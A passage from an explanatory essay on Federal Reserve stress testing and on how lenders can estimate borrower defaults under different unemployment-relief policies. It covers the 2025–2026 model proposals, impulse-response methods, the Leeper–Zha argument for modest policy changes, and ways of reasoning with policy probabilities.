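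A good argument for leaving out emergency relief is that the test is supposed to show whether banks can survive a severe recession by themselves. If the models included a generous programme, banks could operate with less capital, and the government would face more pressure to provide it. But the test still assumes ordinary relief, which is not always the cautious assumption. In the grid, ordinary relief gives a 6% default rate, while replacing only 20% of lost income gives 9%.

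The Federal Reserve could easily run an extra test, using the same scenario with the indicator off and then on, to see how much card losses depend on relief like that of 2020 and 2021. The indicator could not represent a programme with a different mix of measures, or a cut in ordinary benefits.

The Federal Reserve has also adjusted its models during a crisis. The loan loss rates it published for the 2021 test used bank data from December 2020 and included adjustments made because of the pandemic. *Modeled Loss Rates* explains that the adjusted rates give more information about how the Federal Reserve expected the models to treat particular loans under stress. An outsider would also need the unadjusted rates to judge how much the adjustments mattered.

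### Policies that the proposal would average away

The mortgage models explicitly account for one government rule, the requirement in some states that lenders go through the courts to foreclose on a home. Foreclosing this way takes longer and costs more, and the 2025 models projected higher losses on loans in those states.

The October 2025 proposal would instead give every loan the average for the whole portfolio. Suppose lenders lose 30% of the debt on a default in states that require court proceedings to foreclose and 20% elsewhere, and 40% of all loans are in the first kind of state. Every loan would then have a projected loss on default of 24%. For a bank that lent only in states requiring court proceedings, the model would understate that loss by 6 percentage points. The Federal Reserve argues that the legal categories are sometimes ambiguous, that states can change their rules, and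 that similar loans should receive similar treatment. These are reasonable grounds for a capital rule, but averaging makes the model less useful for estimating the effect of a change in foreclosure law.

The proposal would also give every state the same change in unemployment. Previously, the models used past patterns to project which states would be hit hardest, although these vary from one recession to the next. A uniform change would treat banks more evenly, but the same rise in unemployment could still cause more defaults in some states than in others because their benefit rules differ. In the default equation, at 10% unemployment, the default rate is 6% in a state that replaces 50% of lost income and 8% in one that replaces 30%.

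The Federal Reserve proposed a single figure for the time it takes to sell a home after default, which was longer than three-quarters of sales took between 2005 and 2019. That leaves some margin for delays. To test a new foreclosure ban, the Fed could rerun the model with the much longer delays of the pandemic.

### Publishing the models

Under the November 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve would publish full documentation of its models every year, and seek public comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models before using it. The public could comment until 22 January 2026. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised scenarios much like those it had proposed and froze banks' stress capital buffers until 2027, so that the next buffers could reflect the comments.

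The June results therefore had no effect on the buffers. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that total capital at the largest banks fell less than in any test since the Federal Reserve reformed the exercise in 2020. This is weak evidence of how the banks would fare under different relief policies, because the test used one severe recession and mostly the previous year's models.

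On 30 September the Federal Reserve's board approved the changes by six votes to one, largely as proposed. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two annual results when setting the buffer, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report on the vote. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Michael Barr, who voted against, warned that they would considerably weaken the test and with it the banks' ability to withstand losses.

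Averaging two years' stress-test results removes some noise but delays the response to real changes. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 2 points in one year's test and by 4 points in the next, and the fall is larger because the bank's customers have become more fragile since a relief programme ended. The average is 3 points, so the capital requirement rises by only half of the increase in the first year.

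Publishing the models may also change how banks behave. For example, the 2025 test assigned no losses to car leases, although leases had lost money in the past. A bank that knew this had a small incentive to lease cars instead of lending to buyers. The Federal Reserve proposed giving leases the same loss rate as car loans, but banks that can read the full documentation may find other incentives like this one. A stress test of the model should include this effect, which is another way a model can change its own data.

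Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the campaign group Better Markets, argued that the Fed should stop using its stress test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That role would suit policy tests better, because a capital rule needs one number for each bank, while a test of several relief policies produces a range.

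### Imitating a new policy with past surprises

All the grids above depend on an equation that someone has to choose. Economists who study interest rates can estimate the effects of an untried policy without specifying how households and firms make decisions. They look for policy surprises, such as the gap between a central bank's announcement and what financial markets had predicted just before it. Because a surprise is not a response to the state of the economy, what happens afterwards is better evidence of the policy's own effect. The average path an outcome takes after a surprise is called the outcome's impulse response.

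An analyst can imitate an untried policy by adding up several surprises of the right size. Suppose that in the past, an unexpected 10-point rise in the share of lost income replaced faded to 5 points in the next quarter and then to zero. The default rate was 0.4 points lower than it would otherwise have been in the first quarter, 0.6 points lower in the second and 0.2 points lower in the third. To estimate what would happen if the government kept the share 10 points higher for two full quarters, the analyst adds a second surprise of 5 points in the second quarter, because only 5 points of the first remain by then.

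| Quarter | Change in share replaced | Default effect of first surprise | Default effect of second surprise | Total default effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 points | −0.4 | | −0.4 |
| 2 | +10 points | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +2.5 points | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In general, if s(j) is the size of the surprise in quarter j and R(n) is the response n quarters after a surprise of one unit, the effect in quarter h is:

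effect(h) = sum over quarters j up to h of s(j) × R(h − j)

In *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, Wang (2026, first version 2024) used this approach to examine what would have happened if American interest rates had started rising in November 2021 instead of February 2022. Wang estimated that inflation would have fallen more, but output would have shrunk more and for longer.

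Wang also proved that a purely statistical model and a structural model give the same results for the new policy if they imply the same impulse responses. The proof assumes that effects add up and scale with the size of the surprise, so that a surprise four times as large has four times the effect. It also assumes that people's underlying behaviour does not change with the policy. Because both models' results depend on that assumption, their agreement is not evidence that people will keep behaving as before.

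### Why modest changes are safer

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in 2003 that this assumption is reasonable for modest changes in policy. People know that a government or central bank sometimes departs a little from its usual rule, so a small departure gives them no reason to think the rule itself has changed. The behaviour that Lucas warned could change therefore stays roughly the same. Leeper and Zha judged whether a change was modest by comparing its effects with those of typical past policy surprises.

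A simplified version compares the surprises themselves. Suppose past surprises in the share of lost income replaced had a standard deviation of 3 points. A jump from 50% to 90% is more than 13 times that size, well outside ordinary variation. Small surprises can also add up to a change that is no longer modest. Eight quarterly rises of 3 points would each look ordinary, but they total 24 points. If surprises were independent, their total over eight quarters would have a standard deviation of 3 × √8, or about 8.5 points. A 24-point total is 2.8 times that, which suggests a new rule.

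Wang sets similar limits. The method is most credible over short periods and for moderate changes, and least credible when the required surprises are large, persistent and all in the same direction. Emergency relief, such as the repeatedly extended student loan pause, usually requires surprises of this kind.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, from October 2026, shows that even ordinary interest rate policy can exceed these limits. It calculates the best path for American interest rates in 2006 and 2007 using data available at the end of 2005. To produce that path, the central bank would have had to surprise people by a large amount for several quarters in a row. The paper acknowledges that this makes it less believable that people would keep being surprised.

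The alternative is to model a policy that the government announces in advance. People then take the whole path of policy into account from the start, which answers much of Lucas's objection. But the analyst needs evidence on how people respond to news about future policy as well as to current changes. For a year-long relief programme, the analyst might have to estimate separately how borrowers react today to news about benefits in each of the next four quarters. Governments rarely announce large relief programmes, so there are fewer announcements from which to estimate these responses than there are for central bank policy.

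The estimated responses are also uncertain, and treating them as exact can lead to poor decisions. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* simulated one policymaker who treated the estimates as exact and another who averaged over the plausible values. It measured regret, the extra harm compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true responses. The first policymaker's typical regret was almost eight times the second's when policy worked through surprises, and three times when it worked through announcements. A lender that borrows an estimate of how relief affects default should therefore run its grid with the low and high ends of the estimate.

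### Probabilities and missing responses

The lender has to judge how likely each policy is from politics, public finances and what governments did in earlier recessions, because a grid does not show this. The average of 2%, 6% and 9% is about 5.7%, but that is a sensible forecast only if the three policies are equally likely, and the test provides no evidence that they are.

The lender can make that judgement easier by working backwards from the decision. In the first lending example, before counting the cost of refusing, the lender breaks even when relief replaces about 33% of lost income if k is 1, or about 49% if k is 1.3. It then only has to judge whether relief will be above or below the break-even level, without giving every possible programme a probability. If ordinary benefits replace 50%, the loans are fairly safe as long as borrowers are no more fragile than before, but if k is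 1.3, even a small cut in benefits would make them unprofitable.

The test also covers only the responses that someone thought to include. In March 2020, a careful American lender could have varied unemployment, benefits and borrowers' savings and still missed that the student loan pause would erase old defaults and raise credit scores, an effect that no value of r or k represents.
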